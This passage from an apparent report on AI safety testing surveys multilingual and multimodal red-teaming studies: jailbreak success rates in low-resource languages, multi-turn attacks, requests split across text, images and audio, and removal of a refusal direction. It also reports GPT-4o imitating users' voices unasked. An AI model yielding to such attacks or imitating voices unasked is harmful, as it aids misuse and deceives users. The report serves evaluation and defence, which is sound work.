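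The 22 configurations come from only three model families. They include all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of the 16 models. OpenAI's GPT models often showed the expected pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese. The team also checked whether the Grok models seemed safer in other languages only because they failed to understand the requests. Correcting for this changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

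An attack success rate does not reveal whether a failure comes from the model, the request or the language. Zhang's team therefore used a statistical model from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. For model *j*, request *i* and language *l*, the probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ( *α*ᵢ [ (*θ*ⱼ + *δ*ⱼₗ) − (*β*ᵢ + *γ*ₗ + *τ*ᵢₗ) ] )

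The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The first pair of terms describes how robust the model is, and the other three describe how difficult the request is to handle safely:

- *θ*ⱼ is the model's general robustness.
- *δ*ⱼₗ adjusts this for one language, and is negative if the model is less robust there than in English.
- *β*ᵢ is the difficulty of the request in English.
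- *γ*ₗ is the difficulty that the language adds to every request, for all models.
- *τ*ᵢₗ is any further difficulty of this particular request in this language.
- *α*ᵢ is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero. Suppose a request has *α* = 2 and *β* = 0, and a model has *θ* = 1.5. In English, the probability of a safe response is σ(3), or 95.3%, so the model fails 4.7% of the time. If *δ* = −0.2, *γ* = 0.1 and *τ* = 0.6 in Javanese, the sum in the square brackets falls from 1.5 to 0.6, and the failure rate rises to 23.1%. For a more robust model with *θ* = 3, the same change raises the failure rate only from 0.25% to 1.5%. The same language difficulty adds 18 percentage points to one model's failure rate and little more than one to the other's, which is a reason for care when comparing models by the size of their language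 gaps.

*τ* was most often large in the languages with the least text. After adjusting for each language's general difficulty, 44% of requests were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, as were 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. *τ* was especially high for requests about theft and weapons. Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation, although a few bad translations produced extreme values, including one that changed "hot-wire a car" to "warm a car".

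Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, where the same model answered more of the requests safely on some tries but not on others. A single try in Javanese is therefore less informative than one in English, so testers need more repetitions in the languages where they have the fewest people to check the answers.

### One mechanism for refusing

Zhang and colleagues also found that models that refused one kind of harm, such as weapons, generally refused others, such as fraud. In a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying causes of many correlated results, the main factor accounted for 7.4 times as much variation as the next one. The team concluded that models refuse mainly through one shared mechanism, rather than learning to refuse each kind of harm separately. The evidence was weaker on XSafety, where the ratio was 3.3, barely above the team's threshold of 3.

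Research on the internal workings of models supports this conclusion. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the vectors a model computes while processing a request, so removing that direction can stop the model from refusing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the direction carries over across 14 languages.

A model therefore probably doesn't need to learn refusal again for every language. The weak point is more likely the earlier step, where a harmful request in Javanese has to activate the same mechanism as its English version. Developers may therefore be able to improve refusals in many languages at once. The insurer also has reason to use fewer than ten separate harm categories when it looks for general weaknesses, though *τ* shows that particular requests can still fail in particular languages.

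### Why the two studies differ

Migone's metric can only find failures that are absent in English. Suppose a model answers 100 harmful requests in English and Bengali, with these invented results:

| | Safe in Bengali | Unsafe in Bengali | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Unsafe in English | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The model is safer in Bengali, where it gave 12 unsafe answers, compared with 20 in English. Its bypass rate is still 4/80, or 5%, because the metric includes the four requests that failed only in Bengali but not the twelve that failed only in English. In the other direction, 12 of the 88 requests that were safe in Bengali, or 13.6%, failed in English. A bypass rate can never be negative, and some of it may be due to chance. If a model failed at random on 10% of requests in every language, its bypass rate would be 10%, even with no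 gap between languages.

This metric suits Migone's purpose of measuring what an attacker gains by translating a request that failed in English. It does not show whether a model is less safe outside English overall. A tester needs both rows of the table to determine that.

The metric explains why the studies can have opposite results, but not why Migone's figures are so large. If a model answers 80% of requests safely in English, a bypass rate of 21.9% means at least 17.5% of all translated requests got unsafe answers. In the Stanford study, the overall rates were 2.3% to 4.4% for the Claude configurations and 4.2% to 6.6% for the GPT configurations. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of languages. Only three of MultiJail's ten languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) are low-resource, whereas all 78 of Migone's translations are into low-resource languages. The two studies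 also differ in their models, requests and graders, and nobody has yet run both methods on the same responses.

Migone found the highest bypass rates in certain language families, but acknowledges that failed translations may explain part of this pattern. The pattern differed between models, and those differences remained under every control. However, nine of the ten models changed rank depending on which of three methods Migone used to condition on English safety, even though the responses were the same. Buyers therefore shouldn't choose between models based on such a ranking.

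Welo Data (2026) lists Migone as its vice-president of research and innovation. The company offers multilingual testing, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes an evaluation with the same number of models and languages, which used commercial machine translation and an automated grader. Some models gave unsafe answers 20 to 25 percentage points more often in low-resource languages than in English. Others showed a gap of less than six points because they were unsafe in every language. Both studies found that the size of the gap depends heavily on the model, so a developer can't assume that its English results are either the best case or the worst.

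### Longer conversations

Most of these tests consist of one request and one answer, but in a real conversation a user can steer a model towards harmful help over several messages. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues automated such conversations in 2025. According to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), they found that models were about 71% more vulnerable after five turns than after one in English, and up to 195% more vulnerable when the conversation was also in another language.

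These increases are relative, so if the attack success rate were 20% for a first message in English, it would be about 34% after five turns and at most 59% after five turns in another language. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) concludes from the same research that single-turn tests in English substantially underestimate how vulnerable models are.

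Marx and Dunaiski's results fit this. Single translated requests failed against their five commercial models, but conversations over several turns succeeded, with harmful response rates of at least 52.7%, even in English. Conversation length may matter more than language for models that largely resist simple translation attacks. Testing longer conversations also adds to the burden. If the insurer replaced each of its 252,000 single exchanges with a five-turn conversation, the assistant would have to produce 1.26 million replies.

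### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

A model that does not understand a request can appear safe because it gives a useless answer. Anyanwu and colleagues measured this in October 2026. They assembled 400 harmful requests in English, including 228 they wrote themselves to reflect Nigerian circumstances. They had the requests translated into Yoruba, which has around 42 million speakers, and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Two native speakers per language judged whether each response was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood the request. Each percentage below is based on about 120 responses.

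| Model | Harmful: English | Yoruba | Pidgin | Understood: English | Yoruba | Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 6 | 12 | 98 | 92 | 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 | 41 | 23 | 50 | 72 | 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 31 | 31 | 74 | 31 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 11 | 46 | 82 | 8 | 50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13 | 1 | 28 | 99 | 8 | 87 |
| Aya 101 | 60 | 25 | 48 | 68 | 28 | 52 |

Qwen3 had the lowest attack success rate in Yoruba, at 1%, but it understood only 8% of the requests and refused 1%. In Pidgin, where it understood 87%, its attack success rate was 28%, more than twice its English rate. GPT-4o mini refused 47% of the requests in English and 1% in Yoruba, and its attack success rate rose from 18% to 41%. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood all three languages and was about equally safe in each, so a model can understand Yoruba and Pidgin without being much less safe in them than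 in English.

GPT-4o mini surely understands more than half of plain English requests, so its comprehension score of 50% may reflect how the annotators treated short refusals. The attack success rates depend heavily on the requests and graders. Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English requests in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, but gave harmful answers to 34% here.

Even so, the results suggest that risk can rise before it falls as a model gets better at a language. A model that understands almost no Yoruba can't give much harmful help in it. Once it understands more, it can help with harmful requests, and it becomes safe only if its refusals improve too. An update that improves a model's Yoruba could therefore make it less safe in Yoruba, even if the developer hasn't changed its safety training. Developers need to report how often a model understands the requests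 alongside its attack success rate, as Anyanwu and colleagues recommend.

### Harms that translation cannot find

Most multilingual tests start from English requests, so they cover only harms that an English speaker thought of. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that some kinds of harm survive translation almost intact, while others become distorted or disappear. Translated tests also miss harms that exist only because of a country's laws, stereotypes or idioms. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites a case in which a model told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes weaknesses in language from weaknesses in cultural knowledge and recommends testing them separately and together.

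In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised a red-teaming exercise with the non-profit Humane Intelligence to find such harms. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine Asian countries, and 308 people from seven countries took part online. Before the event, the specialists identified the main kinds of bias in their countries. India's group added caste to the organisers' list, and South Korea's added physical appearance.

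The participants then tried to get biased answers from four models, whose names the organisers concealed. They wrote as ordinary users rather than attackers, starting in either English or their regional language and then switching to the other. Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 responses that the specialists had flagged as biased, and 1,887 of the 3,104 that the online participants had flagged. Flattering questions worked particularly well, such as which Chinese city is the richest or which South Korean province has the prettiest people. A filter that looks for insults would probably miss them.

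At the in-person event, 86.1% of the successful attempts used a single message and 69.4% were in a regional language. Neither figure is a failure rate. The first partly reflects the scoring system, which encouraged single messages because the organisers wanted to turn them into benchmarks later. The second would mean that the models failed 2.3 times as often in regional languages as in English only if participants had made the same number of attempts in each. IMDA cautions that participants' fluency influenced the split. The challenge is better evidence that ordinary questions can produce local stereotypes than of how often they do.

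*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a more systematic test covering ten countries, with one language for each. For each country, it has 450 jailbreak prompts and 100 everyday requests that contain a cultural mistake, or 5,500 test cases in all. Half of the types of harm in the jailbreak prompts are specific to the country. One of the South Korean types is fraud involving *jeonse*, a system in which tenants give their landlord a large lump-sum deposit. Translating a list of English fraud requests would never produce prompts about it. Two native speakers per country made the final selection.

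The everyday requests test whether a model points out a cultural problem the user has overlooked. For example, a user might plan to bring chrysanthemums as a thank-you gift in France, where they are associated with death. The cultural sensitivity rate is the share of relevant answers that point out the problem. The table shows, as percentages, the attack success rates in three countries and the averages of both measures across all ten.

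| Model | Attack success: US | South Korea | UAE | Ten-country average | Cultural sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 9.1 | 2.8 | 68.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0 | 7.1 | 21.1 | 5.9 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 7.1 | 29.1 | 40.4 | 18.1 | 60.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1 | 38.9 | 26.2 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4 | 61.8 | 78.4 | 43.4 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 45.3 | 63.8 | 47.1 | 64.4 |
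| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 | 92.0 | 11.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 98.8 | 13.8 |

Average attack success rates varied much more by model (2.8% to 98.8%) than by country (34.5% for the United States to 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates). The rates are high partly because the benchmark keeps only attacks that had already worked on another model. Each country also has its own prompts, so comparing countries is less exact than comparing translations of the same request.

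Grok was by far the safest in the United States, where attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time, compared with 21% to 48% elsewhere. But in the Stanford study, earlier Grok models were least safe in English. Either the newer version behaves differently or the two sets of requests reveal different weaknesses. Either way, a buyer could not have predicted one result from the other.

Models with more cultural knowledge were not always better at resisting jailbreaks. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the most cultural problems, but 43% of the attacks on it succeeded. Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models built for particular countries, and most of them detected fewer than 15% of the cultural problems. Several of these models had low attack success rates mainly because they gave irrelevant or incoherent answers. For example, the French-English model CroissantLLM had an attack success rate of 8.0% but scored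 little better than chance on a general knowledge test.

### New failures or old ones

Each failure mode has its own cause, so one way to tell whether two failures belong to the same mode is to see whether one repair fixes both. A model that refuses a request in English but answers it in Zulu, Javanese and Yoruba probably has one failure mode under three test conditions. The evidence for a shared refusal mechanism and early results from training support this. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, training the open model Llama on safety examples in many languages made it wrongly refuse fewer harmless requests, even in languages left out of the training. The rate fell from 22.0% to 4.9% in Basque and from 19.4% to zero in Georgian.

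A single cause can have different effects in each language, which could explain why the requests that got past GPT-4 differed between languages. If a model links Zulu words to their English equivalents imprecisely, it will misjudge some requests, and a similar imprecision in Scots Gaelic will make it misjudge others. A tester can therefore discover the failure mode in one language, but must test every language to find out which requests it affects.

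*Jeonse* fraud is also an old failure mode in most respects. A model that explains how to forge a Korean property record is helping with document fraud, and it would probably help forge an American one too. The test material is new, and someone who knows the Korean housing market has to write it, but the fix may be the same as for other kinds of fraud.

Gaps in cultural knowledge, by contrast, each have their own cause and need their own repair. Teaching a model about chrysanthemums in France will not help it learn that many people in Türkiye consider it disrespectful to throw away bread. However, such gaps seem to be the smaller part of the problem. When Choi and colleagues raised the cultural issue directly, the ten leading models recognised it 83% of the time, but only 50% when it was a detail in a longer request. In roughly a third of cases, then, the models had the knowledge but did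 not apply it, and a developer might be able to correct that for many countries at once.

For the insurer, then, adding languages mostly multiplies the conditions under which known failures can occur, but some failures are specific to a country. Counting languages can understate the work of testing for these. Customers in Spain and Mexico both speak Spanish but are covered by different insurance laws, so the same answer about a claim may be correct for one and wrong for the other. The insurer could translate its 300 English fraud tests into all twelve languages and still have no test for a scam that exists only in Indonesia.

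Most of the additional work is writing the tests. At the scale of *XL-SafetyBench*, which has 550 tests per country, twelve countries would need 6,600 tests, far fewer than the 252,000 in the full grid. The insurer would also need at least two well-informed people in each country to write or check them. It could run most of these tests as text first, because a model that gets a local law wrong when a customer types a question is unlikely to get it right when the customer asks aloud.

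## Safety across text, images, audio and video

Typed tests can reveal most gaps in a model's local knowledge, but they predict its refusals less reliably. A model may refuse a typed request but answer it when the user says it aloud or shows it in a picture.

A new modality can cause safety failures for three reasons. The model may have learned to refuse harmful requests only when they are typed. A filter built for text can't check pictures or sound. And a model that hears and speaks has abilities that a text model lacks, such as imitating a person's voice. The first two problems let through the same harms that occur in text, so a developer can look for them by converting its text tests into speech and pictures, but the new abilities need new tests.

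### Refusals in speech and pictures

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report for a model that processes speech directly, describes a test of whether the model's safety training carried over from text to speech. OpenAI used a speech generator to turn its text safety tests into recordings, played them to the model and graded transcripts of its spoken replies. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers in 95% of the typed tests and 93% of the spoken ones. It avoided refusing harmless requests in 81% of the typed tests and 82% of the spoken ones, so nearly all of its safety training had carried over.

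Converting tests in this way takes little effort, but the recordings are cleaner than real calls. OpenAI notes that they may not capture background noise, people talking over each other or different tones of voice. Its testers saw anecdotal signs that noise, echoes and interruptions made GPT-4o less safe. Accents seemed to matter less, since the model's refusals did not vary across 27 English voice samples from speakers in many countries.

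Transfer was much weaker in MiniCPM-o 2.6, a small open model. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave the model the same harmful requests in several forms and counted only those it understood. The model gave harmful answers to 15.6% of typed requests, 49.8% of requests that combined text with speech, and 62.3% of requests that combined text with a picture of written words.

Most of the increase came when typed text and another input each carried part of the request. Perhaps neither part alone seemed harmful enough to trigger a refusal. When the whole request came as a single input (text, image, video or audio), the model's average rate was 17.6%, so the three inputs other than text must have averaged only about 18%. When Pan and colleagues retrained the model, it improved most on the input types in its training data, which also suggests that refusals do not automatically extend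 to new combinations.

### Filters for sound and images

A text filter can be useful in a voice product if another program transcribes the conversation first. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, running its existing filter on transcripts of the user's speech and the model's replies. But a transcript leaves out tone, sound effects and the voice itself. If GPT-4o began to speak in the user's voice, the transcript could look harmless. OpenAI therefore added separate filters to detect music and unapproved voices.

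Image generators need several filters because a picture can be part of the request as well as the result. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI lists one filter for the typed request, another for any picture the user uploads and a third for the finished image. For the later GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, OpenAI also lists a check that analyzes the uploaded picture and the typed request together. A photo of a politician and a request to show someone in handcuffs are each harmless, but together they could produce a fake picture of the politician's arrest.

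Filters for live speech also have to be fast, since a user may hear the start of a harmful reply before the model finishes it. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. Their safety checks run throughout the conversation and can interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call.

Any added filter can also block harmless requests. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) found that, across ten open audio models, an audio filter cut harmful answers to plainly spoken harmful requests from 7.1% to 4.4% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.1% to 30.7%. Testers therefore need harmless recordings as well as harmful ones.

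### Harms that need a voice

In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI trained it to use only preset voices, made with actors, and added a filter that stops a reply in any other voice. The filter caught every meaningful deviation from those voices in OpenAI's internal tests. About 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false.

A model that hears speech may also be able to recognise the speaker. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to refuse to identify people from their voices but still name the source of a famous quotation. If a stranger recited the opening of the Gettysburg Address, for example, the model should name Abraham Lincoln. Training raised the share of correct refusals from 83% to 98% and the share of correct answers to permitted requests from 70% to 83%, so the finished model got about one in six permitted requests wrong.

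The refusals also depended on how testers presented the task. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) included two versions of speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings have the same speaker. GPT-4o tended to refuse one version and answer the other.

To find problems like these, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. The work ran from early March to late June 2024 in four phases:

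- 10 people tested an early version with speech and text.
- 30 people tested a version that also accepted images.
- 65 people tested a version that could also produce images.
- 65 people held live conversations with the model in its iPhone app, using sound and video.

The number of testers grew with the model's range, but also as the release approached, so these figures do not show how much of the work each modality caused.

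Two years later, OpenAI began red-teaming GPT-Live before the model had any safety training. The model already followed OpenAI's rules on voice cloning and impersonation. The early findings led OpenAI to concentrate instead on spoken forms of familiar harms: sexual content, self-harm and users' emotional reliance on the model.

OpenAI also built two sets of voice tests, one from real conversations that users had agreed to share and the other from generated speech. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with OpenAI's previous voice mode on six kinds of content, where 1 is a perfect score.

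| | Real conversations: previous | GPT-Live-1 | Generated speech: previous | GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The new model looks much safer, but the comparison puts the previous voice mode at a disadvantage because OpenAI built the tests around cases it handled badly. Results on emotional reliance also differed between the two sets. GPT-Live-1 scored higher than the previous model on generated speech but lower on real conversations, though the drop was not statistically significant. Still, OpenAI notes that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and their failures can be subtler. The insurer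 could start with converted text tests, but it would also need recordings of actual claims calls.

### One request in 24 forms

*Omni-SafetyBench* is the broadest of these comparisons. Pan and colleagues took 972 harmful requests from five existing test sets, in eight categories such as fraud, hate speech and privacy violations. They turned each request into 24 variations, which makes 23,328 tests in total:

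- 4 variations use a single input (text, image, video or audio).
- 8 combine text with one other input.
- 12 combine text and audio with either an image or a video.

The pictures and videos show a generated scene, text or both, and the recordings contain generated speech with or without noise. About a fifth of the generated scenes in pictures and a quarter of those in videos failed a first check that they matched the original request, so the team had to remake them or review them by hand. None of the variations uses a jailbreak technique, so the results show how models handle plain harmful requests, and a determined attacker might succeed more often.

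A model that can't make out a noisy recording may seem safe, just as some models did with Yoruba requests they didn't understand. Pan's team therefore asked each model a separate, harmless question about what it saw or heard. Five judge models compared the reply with the original request to decide whether the model had understood. They also decided whether its response to the harmful request was harmful and whether it was a refusal. People settled the three-to-two votes. The judges' majority verdict on harm matched the human annotators' verdict for 89.6% of the 500 responses checked.

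The benchmark's two main measures count only the requests that a model understood:

conditional attack success rate = harmful answers to understood requests / understood requests

conditional refusal rate = refusals of understood requests / understood requests

Suppose a model understands 50 of 100 spoken requests and gives harmful answers to 15 of those 50. Its conditional attack success rate is 30%, while its ordinary rate is 15% if it gives no other harmful answers. The ordinary rate is closer to the risk users face now, and the conditional rate better indicates what the risk could be if the model's speech recognition improves. But conditional rates are harder to compare between input types, because the requests a model understands in noisy speech may be simpler than those it understands in text.

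Pan's team tested seven open models and four of Google's Gemini models, the only commercial models it found that accepted text, sound and visuals together through an API. The table shows each model's average conditional attack success rate (%) for variations with one, two and three input types, followed by the rate for its least safe variation. The last column shows the model's consistency across variations, where 1 is the most consistent.

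| Model | One input type | Two | Three | Least safe variation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3 | 9.3 | 11.3 | 16.8 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2 | 21.5 | 24.2 | 36.5 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8 | 19.8 | 27.5 | 28.4 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9 | 20.5 | 28.8 | 36.5 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 18.4 | 28.8 | 33.5 | 42.4 | 0.72 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1 | 36.8 | 36.6 | 53.2 | 0.42 |
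| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9 | 25.6 | 36.8 | 50.8 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 26.9 | 33.5 | 37.9 | 44.8 | 0.77 |
| Baichuan-Omni 1.5 | 16.7 | 36.5 | 46.3 | 56.7 | 0.58 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6 | 47.3 | 60.2 | 73.3 | 0.45 |
| Unified-IO2 | 60.3 | 57.8 | 64.9 | 67.8 | 0.83 |

Gemini 3 Pro's attack success rate rose from 6.8% with one input type to 19.8% with two and 27.5% with three. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose only from 7.3% with one to 11.3% with three, so the newer model was not safer with three input types. The two models refused similar shares of the three-input requests (63.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 66.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro). If no response counted as both harmful and a refusal, about three quarters of Gemini 3 Pro's other responses were harmful, compared with a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of the difference therefore came from how the models answered when they didn't refuse.

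Combining more types of input usually made the models less safe, but four of the eleven had their worst result with only two types. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was least safe with text and noisy speech, where attacks succeeded 50.8% of the time, compared with an average of 36.8% with three types. A developer that tested only the combination of text, sound and visuals would miss such weaknesses.

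Eight models were least safe in a variation with a picture, two in a variation with only speech and text, and one in a variation with video. Accepting video would more than double the insurer's test conditions, but these results give some reason to expect a smaller increase in failures. All the videos showed generated scenes or written words, so real footage could still cause other problems.

### Scores for safety and consistency

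Pan and colleagues combine the two rates into one safety score. With *A* for the conditional attack success rate and *R* for the conditional refusal rate, both as fractions, the score is

*S* = (1 − *A*)(1 + *λR*) / (1 + *λ*)

The weight *λ*, which the team set to 0.5, determines how much refusals count. With one input type, Gemini 2.5 Pro had *A* = 0.0725 and *R* = 0.7238, which gives a score of 0.84.

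The formula weights refusals heavily. A model that never gives a harmful answer but steers every conversation to something harmless, without explicitly refusing, scores 0.67, the same as a model that gives harmful answers 27% of the time and refuses the rest. Some published scores also don't match the formula. Gemini 3 Pro's score for three input types is 0.75, but its attack success and refusal rates give about 0.64, a difference too large for rounding or averaging to explain. The underlying rates are therefore a better basis for comparing models.

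The consistency score measures how much the safety scores differ across the 24 variations. If *d* is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically are from their average, the score is

*C* = e⁻⁵ᵈ

A model with the same safety score in every variation has *d* = 0 and a consistency score of *C* = 1, even if its safety score is only 0.3 in all 24 variations. A model that scores 0.9 in half of them and 0.7 in the other half is much safer in every variation, but it has *d* = 0.1 and a consistency score of 0.61.

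Unified-IO2 had the best consistency score of the eleven models because it was consistently unsafe, with average attack success rates between 58% and 65%. VITA-1.5 had the worst consistency score but was safer than Unified-IO2 with one, two and three input types. Consistency scores are more useful for planning tests than for judging safety, because a developer can test a consistent model in fewer variations.

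### Typed and illustrated prompts

Adding a picture does not always make a human-written attack more effective. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2025) reports a study by Appen, a company that provides data and human evaluation for AI. Twenty-six red-teamers wrote 363 prompts that combined text with a picture, plus a text-only equivalent of each. The 726 prompts targeted illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Four models produced 2,904 responses, which 17 annotators rated from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had written them.

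In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same prompts to a later model from each developer, this time with 12 annotators. The table shows attack success rates as percentages.

| 2025 model | With picture | Text only | Later model | With picture | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 30 | GPT-5 | 27 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7 | 14 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 20 |
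| Qwen VL Plus | 45 | 32 | Qwen Omni | 35 | 34 |
| Pixtral 12B | 61 | 64 | Pixtral Large | 50 | 60 |

The 2025 rates match the share of individual ratings of 2 or higher, so they include answers that annotators found only mildly harmful. Over both kinds of prompt, they range from 11% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 62% for Pixtral 12B. If only ratings of 3 or higher count, the range is 6% to 53%, and the four models stay in the same order. The rates differed far more between models than between text and pictures.

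Text-only prompts worked better than prompts with a picture against three of the four 2025 models, most of all against GPT-4o. This doesn't necessarily contradict *Omni-SafetyBench*. In one of Appen's three kinds of picture prompt, the typed text was harmful and the picture was not. Ford and colleagues also did not measure whether the models understood the pictures, so some answers may have been harmless because the model misunderstood the picture.

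The gap between text and pictures had almost disappeared in the later models, except Pixtral Large. GPT-5 was slightly safer than GPT-4o in text but much less safe with pictures. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused fewer requests outright, which may have given them more opportunities to say something mildly harmful. Some of the change could come from the smaller group of annotators. Ford and colleagues also give some different figures for the 2025 models, but the changes they report roughly match the original figures, which the table uses.

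An insurer using GPT-4o might have tested mostly in text, where the model was weaker. If it had kept the same plan after moving to GPT-5, it would have missed the increase in safety failures with pictures.

### Honest mistakes

The claims assistant can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. If it records damage to the left door when the photo shows damage to the right one, a customer may lose money. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions, 58% of which include a picture, come in families of four closely related versions.

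Each model answered every question six times. From the results, Kelly's team estimated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter measure. It got a few questions wrong nearly every time; if its errors had been independent and equally likely on every question, the second figure would have been about 70%.

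Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). Judge models assigned these causes, and a second judge from another developer put the visual share at 72%. These percentages partly reflect the choice of questions, since more than half include a picture and the team kept only questions that some model had got wrong. But even the nine best models were less reliable with pictures, scoring 64% to 89% on the stricter measure, compared with 83% to 97% on text questions.

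Extra reasoning also helped less with pictures. When Kelly's team raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score on the stricter measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for vision. This may be because the model reasons about what it has already extracted from the picture. If it has counted four dents on a car with five, further reasoning starts from the wrong number.

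Testers can't rely on their own sense of what is difficult. People were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on mathematical and symbolic ones, while the reverse was true of the models. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions about images, also found that models were consistently weak at visual tasks that are easy for people.

Testing one version of each question is not enough either. Among the twelve best models in Kelly and colleagues' study, 61% to 85% of the question families with any error had errors in only one of the four versions. But different models often failed on the same version. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models got the same version wrong. The insurer could therefore look for weaknesses in its own model by testing it on photos that other models have got wrong, much as Wan and Wang did with degraded pictures.

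Refusals can add to the errors. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of its attempts at these harmless questions, which lowered its score on the stricter measure from 67.4% to 63.0%. The insurer needs to test the model on ordinary claims photos as well as harmful requests. The photos are easier to grade because someone who has inspected the car can write down the right answer once, and a program can check every later reply against it.

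## Languages and input types in combination

A photographed repair bill in Slovenian differs from a typed English message in both language and input type. An insurer may already know how its assistant handles typed Slovenian and photographed English, but it can use these results to predict how the assistant will handle photographed Slovenian only if language and input type do not interact.

How much the insurer has to test therefore depends on how languages and input types interact. If they don't interact, testing them separately, in 18 settings, is enough. If the interaction is strong and irregular, the insurer has to test all 84 combinations.

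### Predicting a combination from its parts

Suppose a tester measures four attack success rates: *a* in typed English, *b* in typed Slovenian, *c* with pictures of English text and *d* with pictures of Slovenian text. One way to predict *d* from the other three is to add the separate changes:

*d* = *b* + *c* − *a*

Another is to multiply odds. A rate *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a rate of 20% has odds of 0.25. The prediction is then

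odds(*d*) = odds(*b*) × odds(*c*) / odds(*a*)

Interaction is any difference between the predicted and the measured rate. With odds, a single ratio expresses it:

*R* = odds(*d*) × odds(*a*) / (odds(*b*) × odds(*c*))

If *R* is 1, there is no interaction. If *R* is 2, the odds of a harmful answer are twice as high as the separate effects predict. If *R* is below 1, the combination is safer than predicted. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model works the same way, because adding difficulties inside its function σ multiplies the odds. Adding rates instead is easier to interpret, because the interaction is then a number of extra failures per hundred requests, but this method can predict a rate below zero.

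### Seven languages in text and pictures

Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, tested such combinations in English and six other European languages. They took 140 harmful requests, 20 from each of seven categories, and presented each one as typed text and as a picture of the text, both with and without a jailbreak instruction. These four conditions, across seven languages and three models, made 140 × 4 × 7 × 3 = 11,760 conversations. They repeated the test with two more samples of 140 requests.

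In June 2025, the researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL. The table shows average attack success rates (%) without the jailbreak instruction.

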